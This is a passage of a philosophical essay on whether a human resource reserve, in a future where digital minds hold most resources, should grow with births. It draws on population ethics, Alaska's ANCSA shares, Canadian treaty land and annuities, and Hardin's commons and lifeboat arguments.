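If the reserve ought to grow, somebody must have a claim to the extra resources. The claim might belong to the children who could be born, the parents who want them, or humanity as a group. Suppose the reserve can support twenty billion people and is full, digital minds own everything outside it, and humans ask them for enough to support another twenty billion. If the digital minds refuse, have they wronged anybody?

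### Possible people

One answer is that the refusal wrongs the twenty billion people who will now never live, or at least leaves the world much worse than it could have been. This answer usually rests on the total view, which holds that the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, writes this sum as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being, where zero is the point at which a life becomes worth living. Adding any life above zero therefore makes the world better, if nobody else is made worse off.

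In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, Ord (2014) tries to convey how much that could amount to with the example of Britain and Ireland, where fewer than a billion people have ever lived. He thinks it would have been a great loss if the islands had stayed empty while the rest of the world went on as usual.

The best-known objection to the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that for any population, however happy, some much larger population would be better even though every life in it was barely worth living. In Ord's example, a thousand times as many people with lives a hundredth as good would have ten times the total well-being.

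So the total view can favour dividing a reserve among more people as well as enlarging it. Suppose a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of their share and is zero at a share of *z*, below which life is not worth living. If *N* people divide a fixed reserve of size *R* equally, their total well-being is *N* × ln(*R*/(*Nz*)), which is highest when each person has about 2.7 times *z*. This result depends on the logarithm, which is only an assumption.

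On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If the digital minds refuse, the extra twenty billion never exist, so the refusal is not worse for them. The philosopher Jan Narveson described himself as "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Most people who find this attractive treat bad lives differently. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create a man called Zeke, who would suffer for sixty years and never be happy. Pressing it would clearly be wrong, because of what Zeke would go through. The asymmetry is the view that there is moral reason not to create miserable people but none to create happy ones, at least for their own sake. On this view, humans would have a reason to have fewer children if dilution made new lives miserable, but the prospect of good lives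 would be no reason to make room for more.

The asymmetry is popular but hard to justify. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find fault with the philosopher Johann Frick's recent attempt, though they think it is better than earlier ones. Neutrality about happy people is hard even to state consistently, as Greaves shows with an argument from John Broome. Suppose that adding a person with a well-being of 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with a well-being of 100. Then the two enlarged worlds must be equally good, yet the second is better for that person and worse for nobody. Saying that worlds with different populations cannot be ranked avoids this problem, but it implies that a world where one extra birth turned everybody else's bliss into misery would not be worse than the world without it. Person-affecting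 views also face the non-identity problem, which arises when a policy changes which people come to exist.

The total view doesn't win by default. Greaves reports several theorems which prove that no theory of this kind can satisfy every one of certain very plausible conditions, so everybody has to give something up. For a growing reserve, though, both approaches lead to trouble:

1. A claim on behalf of people who don't yet exist must rest either on a complaint they would have at not being created, or on the value their lives would add to the world.
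2. On person-affecting views, nobody has a complaint at not being created.
3. If added value is what counts, as on the total view, resources should go wherever they produce the most well-being.
4. Digital minds would get more well-being than humans from the same resources.
5. So possible people give no reason to spend resources on more humans rather than on more digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom provide most of the support for the fourth step. Besides being cheaper to run, digital minds might think thousands of times faster, and so have thousands of years of experience in a single year. They might also enjoy more intense pleasures. Evolution probably gave animals stronger pains than pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Designers of digital minds wouldn't have to keep that imbalance.

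Any one of these advantages would be enough to favor digital minds. If a human life uses 120 times as much energy as a digital one, as in their earlier example, it would have to be more than 120 times as good to be the better use of that energy. Even if we didn't know whether digital minds live as well as humans or feel nothing at all, they would be the better choice if the chance of their living well were above 1 in 120.

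The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, but disagreed about whether their welfare would be positive overall. If it were negative, the total view would count against creating them. Shiller points out that digital minds might have strong desires but few conscious experiences, and theories of well-being differ on whether satisfying such desires benefits a mind. Most of the experts doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much within ten years of the first digital mind. That matters less here, because the argument from cost holds even for minds with only human capacities, and a reserve should last much longer than ten years.

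In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek challenge the second step, the assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be created. But even if they are right, possible digital minds would presumably have such claims too, and the same resources would satisfy many more of the digital minds' claims.

Replacing the total view with similar views doesn't help much either. On critical-level views, a new life adds value only to the extent that its quality exceeds a fixed standard, and digital lives that need few resources could exceed it as easily as human ones. On the average view, adding humans would make things worse if digital minds had better lives than they did.

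The total view also counts against keeping the reserve humans already have. Shulman and Bostrom write that on a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand everything to the more efficient minds and die out once humans are no longer useful. Anyone who defends a human reserve has therefore rejected the total view as a complete guide, and cannot easily use it to argue for a larger reserve.

### Uncertainty, variety and partiality

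Shulman and Bostrom think uncertainty about which moral view is right most plausibly supports setting aside at least some resources for existing humans, but it doesn't support doing the same for additional humans. When the choice is between an extra human and extra digital minds, neither of which exists yet, person-affecting views give no reason to prefer the human. The total view gives a reason to prefer the digital minds, so even slight confidence in that view is enough to decide the choice in their favor.

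Uncertainty about which moral theory is true may not protect existing humans much either. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, examine a rule that weights each theory by how likely it is to be true and by how much is at stake if it is. In one of their examples, people accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each planet supports a tenth of the Earth's population, at half the quality of life, for 200,000 years. The gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view, so the rule recommends settlement unless the total view is about 100 million times less likely to be true. The gain would be larger still if the settlers were digital minds that needed fewer resources than humans.

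The calculation assumes that making an existing person better off has the same value under both theories. Greaves and Ord find the result much less clear when they use a scale designed to give each theory equal influence. Handfield, in *A good exit*, thinks it highly implausible that any meaningful common scale exists. Greaves and Ord accept that someone could reasonably reject the rule because of their results.

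Another reply is that a universe full of copies would lack valuable variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, compares a vast population of excellent and very different lives with an equally large population of identical copies of the best-off among them. The copies have more well-being in total, but many people would think their world was worse. On the paper's view, each experience adds less value the more experiences like it there are, up to a limit. Human lives could then be worth having even if the same resources would make a digital mind happier.

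This is a much better argument for having some humans than for having more of them. If twenty billion people have nearly exhausted the value of human kinds of experience, another twenty billion will add little. If they are nowhere near exhausting it, extra humans add almost their full value, but so do digital minds of any kind that is still rare, and those need fewer resources. Engineers might also build digital minds with human-like experiences. In replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill suggests that a diverse and joyful future might reach only a small fraction of its possible value if all the lives in it were human-inspired. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from copies of the same life to a variety of lives makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the move is like choosing a long life of varied experiences over endless repeats of one's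 best moment.

Humans might instead say openly that they favour their own kind. Shulman and Bostrom note that states do something similar when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. They also warn that people have used such doctrines to justify oppression, and ask whether this one would resemble a belief in racial supremacy. Favouring those who share one's social life might be more respectable than favouring those who share one's species. But this standard would not exclude digital minds, since a person may have closer ties to an AI assistant than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

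Even if this partiality is legitimate, digital minds have no duty to share it. Parents may feed their own child before a stranger's, but their love for the child places no duty on the stranger. In the same way, humans could perhaps justify spending their own reserve on raising more humans rather than giving it up to more efficient minds, but that doesn't explain why digital minds would owe them a larger reserve. Designers could build digital minds that want to support humans, which Shulman and Bostrom think might be permissible, but wanting to provide that support wouldn't mean that the digital minds owed it.

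### Parents

Would-be parents have a stronger claim than possible children because they already exist. If they cannot have a child they want, they are worse off, and a person-affecting view can take that into account. Ord thinks the main benefit to parents is probably the special relationship with their child, and that the joy of it often outweighs the money and leisure they give up. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Handfield discusses, compares people's dismay at the thought of human extinction to the feelings of someone who has planned on having children and then finds they cannot.

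A few philosophers would give this interest no weight. As Meijers notes, David Benatar argues that bringing people into existence is always wrong, and others hold that there is always some reason against it. If Benatar were right, parents could hardly ask others to help them have children, but most people don't accept his conclusion.

But everybody who wants to raise a child could do so without the population growing, as long as fertility stayed at or below replacement. Growth comes from larger families, where the strength of parents' interest in having another child varies more. A couple with five children already have the kind of relationship Ord describes, although a sixth child would bring another. For the Amish, a large family is often part of the life they are trying to lead, so a limit of two children would probably harm them much more than it would harm most couples.

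An interest in having a sixth child is also not in itself a claim to resources for that child. If the parents may divide their own share again, nobody has stopped them from having the child, but they have no assurance that the child will live as well as they did. The legal right to found a family may or may not include that assurance, but the child has at least as much interest in it as the parents do.

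### Humanity as a group

Some philosophers think that humanity matters over and above the people in it. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical essay on extinction, suggests that few people, when pressed, take the word to mean all living humans, and that most have in mind something more like a corporation, separate from its members. According to Fanciullo, Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that responding properly to this value requires being disposed to ensure humanity's survival. Samuel Scheffler likewise thinks that some reasons to extend the chain of generations don't depend only on how good the future lives would be.

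A generation extends the chain whether it is larger or smaller than the last. If humanity has an interest in lasting, then, replacement is enough. The same is true of a simple model that Handfield uses to describe what people gain from having successors:

*w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*) = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*)

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the well-being of generation *i*. It consists of private goods *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, which the generation itself produces and enjoys, and shared goods *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, which it gains when later generations carry on its projects. *n* is the number of generations, not the number of people in them.

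Growth might even shorten the chain. If a reserve holds enough fuel to support ten billion people for a million years, it will support twenty billion for only half as long. Handfield compares two possible histories of the species with the same number of equally good lives. In one, a population the size of New York's soon dies out, and in the other, a population the size of that of Swindon, England, lasts far longer. He sees no reason to prefer either. Someone who agrees with Frick would presumably prefer the longer history, and so have a reason to keep the population small.

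A very small population could die out in a single disaster or lose skills it needs, so a group that wanted to last would have good reason to grow until it had a margin of safety. Ten billion people are far above that level. The long decline that Spears and colleagues describe could eventually bring humanity closer to it, but people would then need more births rather than a larger reserve.

Humans might also want to keep their political weight in a world they share with digital minds, who could outvote them. More births wouldn't achieve this, because humans cannot multiply as fast as software. Humans would therefore need constitutional protection whatever the size of their population.

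### A child once born

The puzzles about possible people disappear once a child exists, because that child will be worse off without food, shelter and care. Shulman and Bostrom say the same of digital minds that already exist. A girl born into the full reserve has as strong a claim to a decent minimum as the twenty billion people already there, because she did not choose to be born later than them or to have five older siblings.

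A child's claim depends on her having been born. It doesn't imply that anyone owed it to her to create her, or that the treaty must reserve resources for however many children people might have. Similarly, a host who promises to feed every guest at a party hasn't promised to invite more.

Promising to provide for everyone who is born does give people a reason to care how many are born. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict how fast anybody could do this, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. They would need the restriction only because they accepted that somebody had to look after the babies. The philosopher Nicholas Agar similarly argues that humans have a reason not to create "posthumans" with greater moral status or capacity for well-being,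 because humans might have to give up resources to them once they existed.

The girl's claim also leaves open whether her parents, the other people living on the reserve, or the digital minds outside it must provide for her. Under a closed roll, she would get only what her parents could leave her. If they had already given their whole share to her brothers and sisters, she would still have the same claim to a decent life as everyone else, but the treaty would not require anyone to meet it.

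## A fixed total or an amount for each person

Five rules cover most of the ways the treaty could provide for a girl born into a full reserve, and each leaves someone with less. Three have come up already, namely an equally divided fixed total, a per-head guarantee and a closed roll. The treaty could also cap a per-head guarantee, which would become a fixed total once the combined amount reached a maximum. Or it could give shares to family lines, so that each founding family keeps its share permanently and its living members divide it equally.

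If shares belong to the people on a closed roll, a father can leave his whole share to his eldest son. If they belong to family lines, nobody can disinherit the younger children, but somebody has to decide which line a child belongs to, since the parents usually come from different lines. If children join their mother's line, a man can have any number of them without reducing his own relatives' shares. If children inherit from both lines, the lines soon merge and the rule becomes ordinary inheritance.

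### Three doublings

Suppose ten billion people start with 100 units of resources each, and their number doubles three times, which takes about 209 years at 1% growth a year. Half of the families only replace themselves, so they still have five billion members. The other half grow from five billion to 75 billion. Any ceiling is twice the original total.

| Rule | Total at the end | Each member of a family that didn't grow | Each member of a family that grew | Who pays for growth |
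|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | unchanged | 12.5 | 12.5 | all humans equally |
| Per-head guarantee | 8 times | 100 | 100 | holders of the remaining resources |
| Closed roll | unchanged | 100 on average | 6.7 on average | children of large families, unevenly |
| Per-head guarantee with a ceiling | 2 times | 25 | 25 | outsiders for one doubling, then all humans |
| Family lines | unchanged | 100 | 6.7 | all members of the families that grew |

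With a fixed total, each person's share halves every time the population doubles, falling to 50, then 25, then 12.5. The ceiling delays this by one doubling. Either way, people in families that never grew lose as much as people in families that did. Dividing the resources by family line protects them, as separate endowments would, but much of the loss then falls on the children of large families.

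The human population may also shrink, as most forecasts suggest. A fixed total would then leave more for each person, while a guaranteed amount per person would leave more for digital minds. Humans who couldn't predict whether their population would grow or shrink might ask for whichever total was larger. Digital minds would then give up more if the population grew and gain nothing if it shrank, so they would probably insist on a ceiling on humanity's total.

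### A quadrillionth each

Bostrom and Shulman's quadrillionth of the accessible universe for everybody is a per-head guarantee without a ceiling, if it covers people born later. About 8.3 billion people are alive now, so together they would hold 8.3 millionths of the universe. If they increased by 1% a year, they would claim all of it after

ln(10¹⁵ / (8.3 × 10⁹)) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,180 years

For most of that time, the guarantee would take up only a small share of resources. Humans would have claims to 1% of everything after about 710 years, 10% after about 940, and half after about 1,110. They would claim the other half in the last seventy years.

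If each person had a claim to about 400,000 stars, nearly all the claims after 1,180 years would be to stars that no human had visited. Ships travelling at almost the speed of light for that long could reach perhaps 30 million stars, enough for roughly 70 people, if stars are as dense everywhere as they are near the Sun.

Titles still matter to anyone else who wants to use those places. Digital minds that settled a distant galaxy could later learn that human births had given someone else a right to it. A closed roll would remove that risk, because humans would hold 8.3 millionths of the universe however many descendants they had, leaving more than 99.999% free of human claims. A cap of 10%, the share Bostrom and Shulman suggest for incumbent humanity, would take effect at 100 trillion people.

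### Recipients who can copy themselves

A guarantee fails much sooner if its recipients can multiply at will, as Shulman and Bostrom argue about a universal basic income. Suppose taxes pay ten billion humans 1,000 units a year each, ten times what a human needs to survive, and a digital mind needs a 120th as much as a human, the ratio in their energy example. If a million digital minds then gain an equal right to the payment, and their number doubles every year while tax revenue stays the same, each payment shrinks.

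If the number of digital minds doubles every year, there are over 90 billion of them within 17 years, and each recipient's payment is too small to keep a human alive. The payment is still about 120 times what a digital mind needs, so copying can continue for another seven years, until about 12 trillion recipients each get just enough to run a digital mind. Slower copying would only delay this.

Paying people unequally wouldn't necessarily help. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the state spent its money wherever it did the most good, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. They conclude that a society would have to favour humans over minds with equal moral status and greater need, limit how fast digital minds reproduce, or do some of both.

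If resources are reserved for humans, it matters who counts as human. Bostrom and Shulman think that a person can survive as a computer emulation of their brain, if it is accurate enough, much as people survive a coma. If so, people who upload should keep their share. But an uploaded person can make copies of themselves. If each copy were entitled to a quadrillionth of the universe, one person whose copies doubled in number every day would have a claim to all of it within 50 days.

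The treaty could restrict the roll to humans with biological bodies, which would be easy to check but would penalise people who uploaded because they were dying. The restriction would also be hard to reconcile with a principle that Bostrom and Shulman put forward for consideration, that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status whatever they run on.

It seems better to split one share among a person and all their copies, much as the critique of *AI 2040* proposed for clones. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates. They also note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the old one. A shared entitlement works at first in either case, and it is fairer to copies than to children, because a copy, unlike a child, can remember deciding to divide the share.

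The argument doesn't cover copies that someone else made from a stolen file. It also weakens over time, as copies lead separate lives and have children. A mind that two uploaded people design together would be even harder to classify, since it is neither copied from anyone nor born as a human. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law may treat minds of equal status differently for practical reasons, for example by limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. The drafters could use the same reasoning to keep designed minds off the roll, but they would have to say so in advance.

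### Alaska's closed roll

Governments in North America tried versions of most of these rules when they promised land or money to peoples whose land they wanted. Those peoples gave up territory in return, so they have a stronger claim to what they were promised than humans have to distant stars. Humans could make a case for the Earth that is closer to theirs.

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act became law on 18 December 1971. It ended Alaska Natives' land claims in exchange for $962.5 million and 44 million acres, according to *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations*. A memo by the House Subcommittee on Indian, Insular and Alaska Native Affairs notes that the land and money went to corporations that Alaska Natives organised, not to tribes, clans or families. Anyone alive on that date who was at least one-quarter Alaska Native could receive 100 shares in their corporation. People born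 later had to wait for relatives to pass shares on.

Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes how this worked in Utqiagvik, a town in the far north. The Act transferred 340 square miles nearby to the local corporation, which offered home sites to its original shareholders. One 37-year-old father of four had ten shares from his mother but didn't qualify for a site. He rented an old hut outside town, where a truck refilled the water tank as often as twice a day.

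In *Public Law 100-241* (1988), the U.S. Congress later let each corporation's shareholders decide whether Natives born after the cutoff could receive shares. Shareholders have a reason to refuse, because more shares mean a smaller dividend on each. At one corporation with a large government contracting business, 100 shares paid about $20,000 in 2021. If it gave 100 shares each to as many descendants as it had original shareholders, and profits stayed the same, the payment would fall to about $10,000. Some opponents of new shares also say that the original shareholders gave up early dividends to build the business.

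By the end of 2021, half of the twelve regional corporations had nevertheless issued shares to descendants. Only about half a dozen of the more than 150 village corporations had done so, partly because issuing them requires surveys, actuaries and lawyers that small corporations struggle to afford. The regional votes show that people will sometimes dilute their own shares for later generations, although half of the regional corporations had still not done so after fifty years.

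Alaska Public Media also reports several ways corporations have eased the dilution. One issues 30 shares at birth and 70 more at eighteen. Another gave descendants 50 shares and planned to add five a year for a decade. A third admits only adults, and when it opened its roll it gave elders 100 extra nonvoting shares. These rules change when dilution happens and whom it affects most, but the same profits are still divided among more shares.

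A person can also have a say in how shared resources are managed without receiving much income from them. One woman who inherited three shares, which sometimes paid her $20 a quarter, won a seat on her corporation's board. The managers of a human reserve could similarly give every newborn an equal vote without an equal income. But Alaskans who inherit little can look for jobs, and the state pays them a separate oil dividend. If machines did all the work, people who inherited nothing could vote but would have no wages to live on.

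### Divided inheritances

Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the United States split many reservations into parcels, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. It declared much of the remaining land "surplus" and opened it to settlers. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, through the sale of this surplus and of parcels the government no longer held in trust. If shares in a resource went only to a fixed list of people, who could then sell them, their descendants could similarly be left without a share.

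Parcels that stayed in trust had a different problem. When an owner died without a will, the heirs usually received fractions of the whole parcel instead of separate pieces. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners. The tract earned $1,080 a year, and the owner of the smallest fraction was due one cent every 177 years. Administering the tract cost the government an estimated $17,560 a year.

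Inheritance can divide land into tiny shares even without population growth. If every couple has two children, each child inherits half of the father's parcel and half of the mother's. After ten generations of marriages between unrelated people, each parcel has 1,024 owners, and each person owns a 1,024th of 1,024 different parcels. Everybody still owns as much land in total as each founder did, but hardly anybody can build a house on it. The drafters of a human reserve could avoid this by giving people shares in a common fund rather than particular stars, as long as people trusted the fund's managers.

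### Which year's population counts

A guarantee of a fixed amount per person must specify when to count people. The Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan's *First Nations Land Claims* explains that some of the treaties Canada made with First Nations in what is now Saskatchewan promised one square mile for each family of five, or 128 acres a person, while others promised 32 acres a person. None stated when officials had to set the land aside, so it was unclear which year's population to use.

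Many bands received too little land or none. In 1976 the governments agreed to give each of these bands 128 acres per person, based on its population at the end of that year, minus the land it already had. They settled only three claims this way, partly because suitable public land was scarce. Five First Nations sued after the governments went back in 1987 to using the population at the first survey and offered land only for people the surveyors had missed.

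The federal method was a little broader than a headcount on survey day. According to the Government of Canada (1985), officials also added absent members, people who joined the treaty later and newcomers from bands that had never received land. They did not add children born into the band after the survey.

In 1990, a new Office of the Treaty Commissioner proposed a compromise it called the Equity Formula. It applies the percentage of members who originally got no land to the current population. If a band had 100 members in 1880, surveyors set aside land for only 60 of them, and the band now has 1,000 members, it would be owed land for 40% of them, or 400 people.

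| Rule | Calculation | Acres still owed |
|---|---|---|
| Population at the first survey | 40 × 128 | 5,120 |
| 1976 formula | 1,000 × 128 − 60 × 128 | 120,320 |
| Equity Formula | 40% of 1,000 × 128 | 51,200 |

The Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan also subtracts the land first surveyed from the Equity Formula's result, which would leave 43,520 acres in this example. That seems to subtract the same land twice, since the 40% already excludes it. With or without this subtraction, the promise is ambiguous enough that the amounts calculated from it differ by a factor of more than twenty.

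Under the compromise, later births count only to the extent that the government failed to deliver on time. A band whose 100 members had all received land in 1880 would get nothing more after growing to 1,000. This gives the stronger party a reason to deliver promptly. The rule would also matter for a human reserve, because a treaty might assign people resources that nobody could hand over for centuries.

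The governments and most of the bands signed an agreement in September 1992. The Government of Canada's *Guide to the Saskatchewan Treaty Land Entitlement Framework Agreement* (1993) lists 26 bands, which would receive $446.4 million over twelve years and could buy up to about 1.58 million acres. According to the encyclopedia, the agreement covered 25 First Nations, about $539 million and just over two million acres, and reserves would eventually cover just over 2% of Saskatchewan, where about 10% of people were status Indians (people registered under the Indian Act).

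### The Robinson annuities

From 1818, the Crown paid for land in Canada with annuities based on the number of people who occupied it at the time of the agreement, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *The Robinson Treaties (1850)*. Because people were counted only once, each annuity was in effect a fixed total, even though it was calculated per person.

The two Robinson treaties of 1850 also set fixed totals. The Anishinaabe north of Lakes Huron and Superior gave up their territories for £600 and £500 a year forever, or about $1.70 and $1.60 a person. A chief from Lake Huron had asked for $10 a person, the standard amount under earlier treaties, but the Crown's negotiator refused. The annuities would not rise with births, so population growth would reduce each person's share. But if either group fell below two-thirds of its 1850 size, its annuity would shrink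 in proportion.

In 1876 the Canadian Parliament voted $14,000 to raise the annuities from 96 cents to $4 a person, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024). Those sums imply about 4,600 recipients, compared with 2,662 in 1850, so the population had apparently grown, although officials may have missed some people in the first count. Each person's payment had dropped by about two-fifths before Parliament raised it.

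Parliament raised the annuities in 1875 because of an unusual clause in the treaties. The clause required the Crown to increase the annuity if the ceded land earned enough for it to do so without a loss, up to £1 (then about $4) a person or any further sum that the monarch chose to order. The payment has stayed at $4 since then.

In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously that the Crown had dishonoured this promise for almost 150 years. The Crown must pay up to $4 a person when the revenue allows. It must also consider from time to time whether it can afford more than that, and courts may review its decision. It has to weigh the number of beneficiaries and their needs against what it has earned from the land and the needs of everyone else in Ontario and Canada. More births therefore strengthen the case for a larger annuity but do not guarantee one. The judges rejected the idea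 that the treaties promised a "fair share" of the revenue.

Such broad discretion allowed for very different amounts. The Huron nations settled their past claims for $10 billion in 2023. The Superior nations asked for about $35.7 billion, and in January 2025 the federal and Ontario governments decided on $3.6 billion. In *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), an Ontario Superior Court of Justice judge let that figure stand, finding it within the range of honourable results.

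Once the annuity was $4 for each person, births no longer reduced each person's share, but inflation reduced what it could buy. *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity* (Farrell, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation, whose members still get the $5 a year that their ancestors accepted in 1899. At 3% inflation, $5 would have lost about 98% of its purchasing power since then. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* states that annuities will remain the same for now. It adds that a trial over another treaty's annuities ended in February 2026 and that the court has not yet issued its decision.

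A guarantee for each human would have to be defined in something more durable than money. Even a fixed amount of energy that covered every human need would be a shrinking share of a growing economy, and might give people much less influence over time. A fixed fraction of all resources for each person wouldn't shrink in that way, but if the population kept growing, those fractions would eventually add up to all the resources there are.

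The Anishinaabe at least had independent courts that could rule against the Crown. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that humans might rely on "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Such a bot could have raised the Robinson annuities as soon as the land became profitable. In Saskatchewan, it could have applied the right year's population only if its designers had specified the year or left the choice to the system's judgment. Bostrom and Shulman think such judgment may be possible, and that two parties who distrust each other could build the system together. However, a less capable party might not notice a flaw that the other had hidden in it.

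## Hardin's commons and lifeboat

In his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that a guaranteed living for everybody and the freedom to have any number of children could not last together. A human reserve that gives every newborn an equal share combines the two. Economists now cite the essay mainly on subjects like fisheries, but Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) point out in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* that Hardin's main target was population growth.

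### The pasture and the fund

Hardin asked his readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow keeps everything it sells for, a gain Hardin wrote as +1. The extra grazing harms every herder, so the cow's owner bears only a fraction of the loss of −1. The herders therefore keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Thirty years later, *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998) described parenthood in the same way, with parents getting the emotional rewards of a child and the whole population sharing the economic losses.

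If every family had to live on its own resources, Hardin wrote in 1968, the public would have no reason to care how many children it had. A welfare state gives the public a reason, because other people help to support those children. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People share a limited resource, and everybody born has an equal claim to it.
2. Parents get most of the benefit of having another child.
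3. Everybody who shares the resource bears the cost.
4. So parents will go on having children even when the total cost exceeds the benefit.
5. Appeals to conscience will not stop this for long, because people who respond to them leave fewer descendants than people who don't.
6. So the society must either accept ruin or adopt "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

Hardin used "mutual coercion" to mean something like the law against robbing banks. A person might like to rob one, but votes for the law because other people would rob banks too.

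Suppose a fund divides 100 million units a year equally among a million people, so each gets 100. One more child lowers everyone's payment by 100/1,000,001, or about 0.0001 units. The existing members together lose about 100 units, which go to the child, but the two parents lose only about 0.0002 units between them.

Restraint is just as ineffective. If every other couple has two children and nobody dies, each person's payment falls to about 50, even for a couple who stayed childless. Separate endowments would have protected that couple from the drop.

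Overgrazing destroys the pasture's grass, but a birth leaves the fund's total payout at 100 million units and only moves money from the existing members to the new one. This dilution becomes ruin only when payments fall below what a person needs to live. A fuel reserve is more like the pasture, since a larger population would burn through it sooner.

### Whether parents behave like herders

Unlike herders with their cows, parents don't sell their children, and no payment relieves them of all the work of raising one. Let *b* be the value of another child to a couple, and *c* the time, effort and money they would spend on the child beyond the child's own payment, both measured in units. With the fund, the couple gain from having the child if *b* − *c* is more than 0.0002. If they had to provide the child's 100 units themselves, they would gain only if *b* − *c* were more than 100. The guarantee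 therefore changes the decision only for couples whose *b* − *c* is between those two figures. It makes no difference to a couple who wouldn't want a third child even if somebody else paid for everything.

Low fertility in countries with generous family benefits suggests that there are many such couples. Hardin answered with the fifth step of his argument, that the descendants of people who don't hold back gradually replace those who do. He later wrote that it takes only "one less than everyone" to ruin a system of voluntary restraint. Hanson's argument about fast-growing minorities is much the same. Both work only if enough children from large families have large families themselves, as Amish children have so far.

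Another objection is that real commons rarely worked like Hardin's pasture. Frischmann and colleagues say that he confused a commons with open access, and that his story assumes the herders cannot talk to each other and cooperate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2009 for showing how communities manage shared resources without either private owners or a central authority. Hardin partly conceded the point in 1998, when he wrote that, judging by his critics, his biggest mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He said a managed commons might work or fail, depending on the details.

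That concession helps a human reserve less than one might expect. The reserve would have managers and accounts, and nobody could take more than one share, but if every birth automatically created another share, nobody would be managing the number of shares. A community can manage work and consumption very well without limiting births at all. Hardin gives an example in *Tragedy of the Commons*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as his essay. The Hutterites hold their goods in common, and he reports that in colonies of up to about 150 people, shame is enough to stop members from working too little or taking too much. Hutterite women nevertheless once had nine children on average.

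The same entry describes stinting, a rule on some English pastures that limited each herder to a fixed number of animals. The closest equivalent for a reserve would be a limit on claims, such as a closed roll, which leaves parents free to have as many children as they like. Hardin recognised private property as a remedy for other kinds of commons, but as Frischmann and colleagues note, his essay doesn't explicitly consider it for population. His step from a shared burden to compulsory limits on births is therefore the weakest in his argument.

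### The lifeboat

Six years later, in *Lifeboat Ethics*, Hardin (1974) applied similar reasoning to whole nations. He compared each rich country to a lifeboat with the world's poor swimming around it. The boat holds 50 people and has room for ten more, and 100 swimmers are asking to come aboard. If the passengers take everybody, 150 people crowd into a boat built for 60 and they all drown. If they take ten, they have to choose which ten, and they lose the spare capacity that would protect them in an emergency. Hardin recommends taking nobody, though passengers who feel guilty may give up their own seats.

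He then adds population growth. In 1973 the United States had a population of 210 million, which was doubling every 87 years. He imagines it sharing its resources equally with seven poorer countries whose combined population is also 210 million but doubles every 21 years. After 87 years there would be 420 million Americans and 3.54 billion others, so each American would be sharing with more than eight people. Hardin admits that these trends might change, but he expects growth to slow faster in the United States, which would make the ratio worse.

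His main target was a proposed world food bank, which countries would contribute to when they could and draw from when they were short. He predicted that rich countries would do nearly all the giving and poor countries nearly all the taking, and that the rulers of poor countries would have no reason to save for bad harvests. *Living on a lifeboat* (Hardin, 1974), a longer version of the essay, compares food aid to a ratchet. Hardin argued that a crop failure without aid cuts a population back to what its land can support, whereas aid keeps the population growing, so the next failure is larger, until the whole system collapses. He therefore opposed both the food bank and unrestricted immigration as long as no world government controlled reproduction.

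A per-head guarantee for humans, supplied by digital minds, would resemble the food bank more than the pasture. In the shared fund, parents lose 0.0002 units when they have a child, but under the guarantee no human would lose anything, so humans would have even less reason to agree on restraint. The digital minds would bear the whole loss and might reasonably want a say.

It is not clear whether humans or digital minds are the passengers in Hardin's lifeboat. Digital minds would hold nearly all the resources, like the passengers, but could also multiply much faster than humans, like the swimmers. Someone who accepted Hardin's reasoning would tell humans not to share a basic income with digital minds, and digital minds not to promise support for every human birth.

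### What happened to the forecasts

Hardin warned that aid might help India's population grow from 600 million to 1.2 billion by 2001. The census that year counted about 1.03 billion, not far from his figure, but he was wrong about the consequences. The economist Amartya Sen, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1994, reported that food production per person had risen by 23% in India between 1979–81 and 1991–93, and by 22% in Asia as a whole. Food had also become cheaper relative to other goods. In Africa, production per person fell by 6%, but Sen attributed this mainly to war, dictatorship and economic decline, and partly to the climate.

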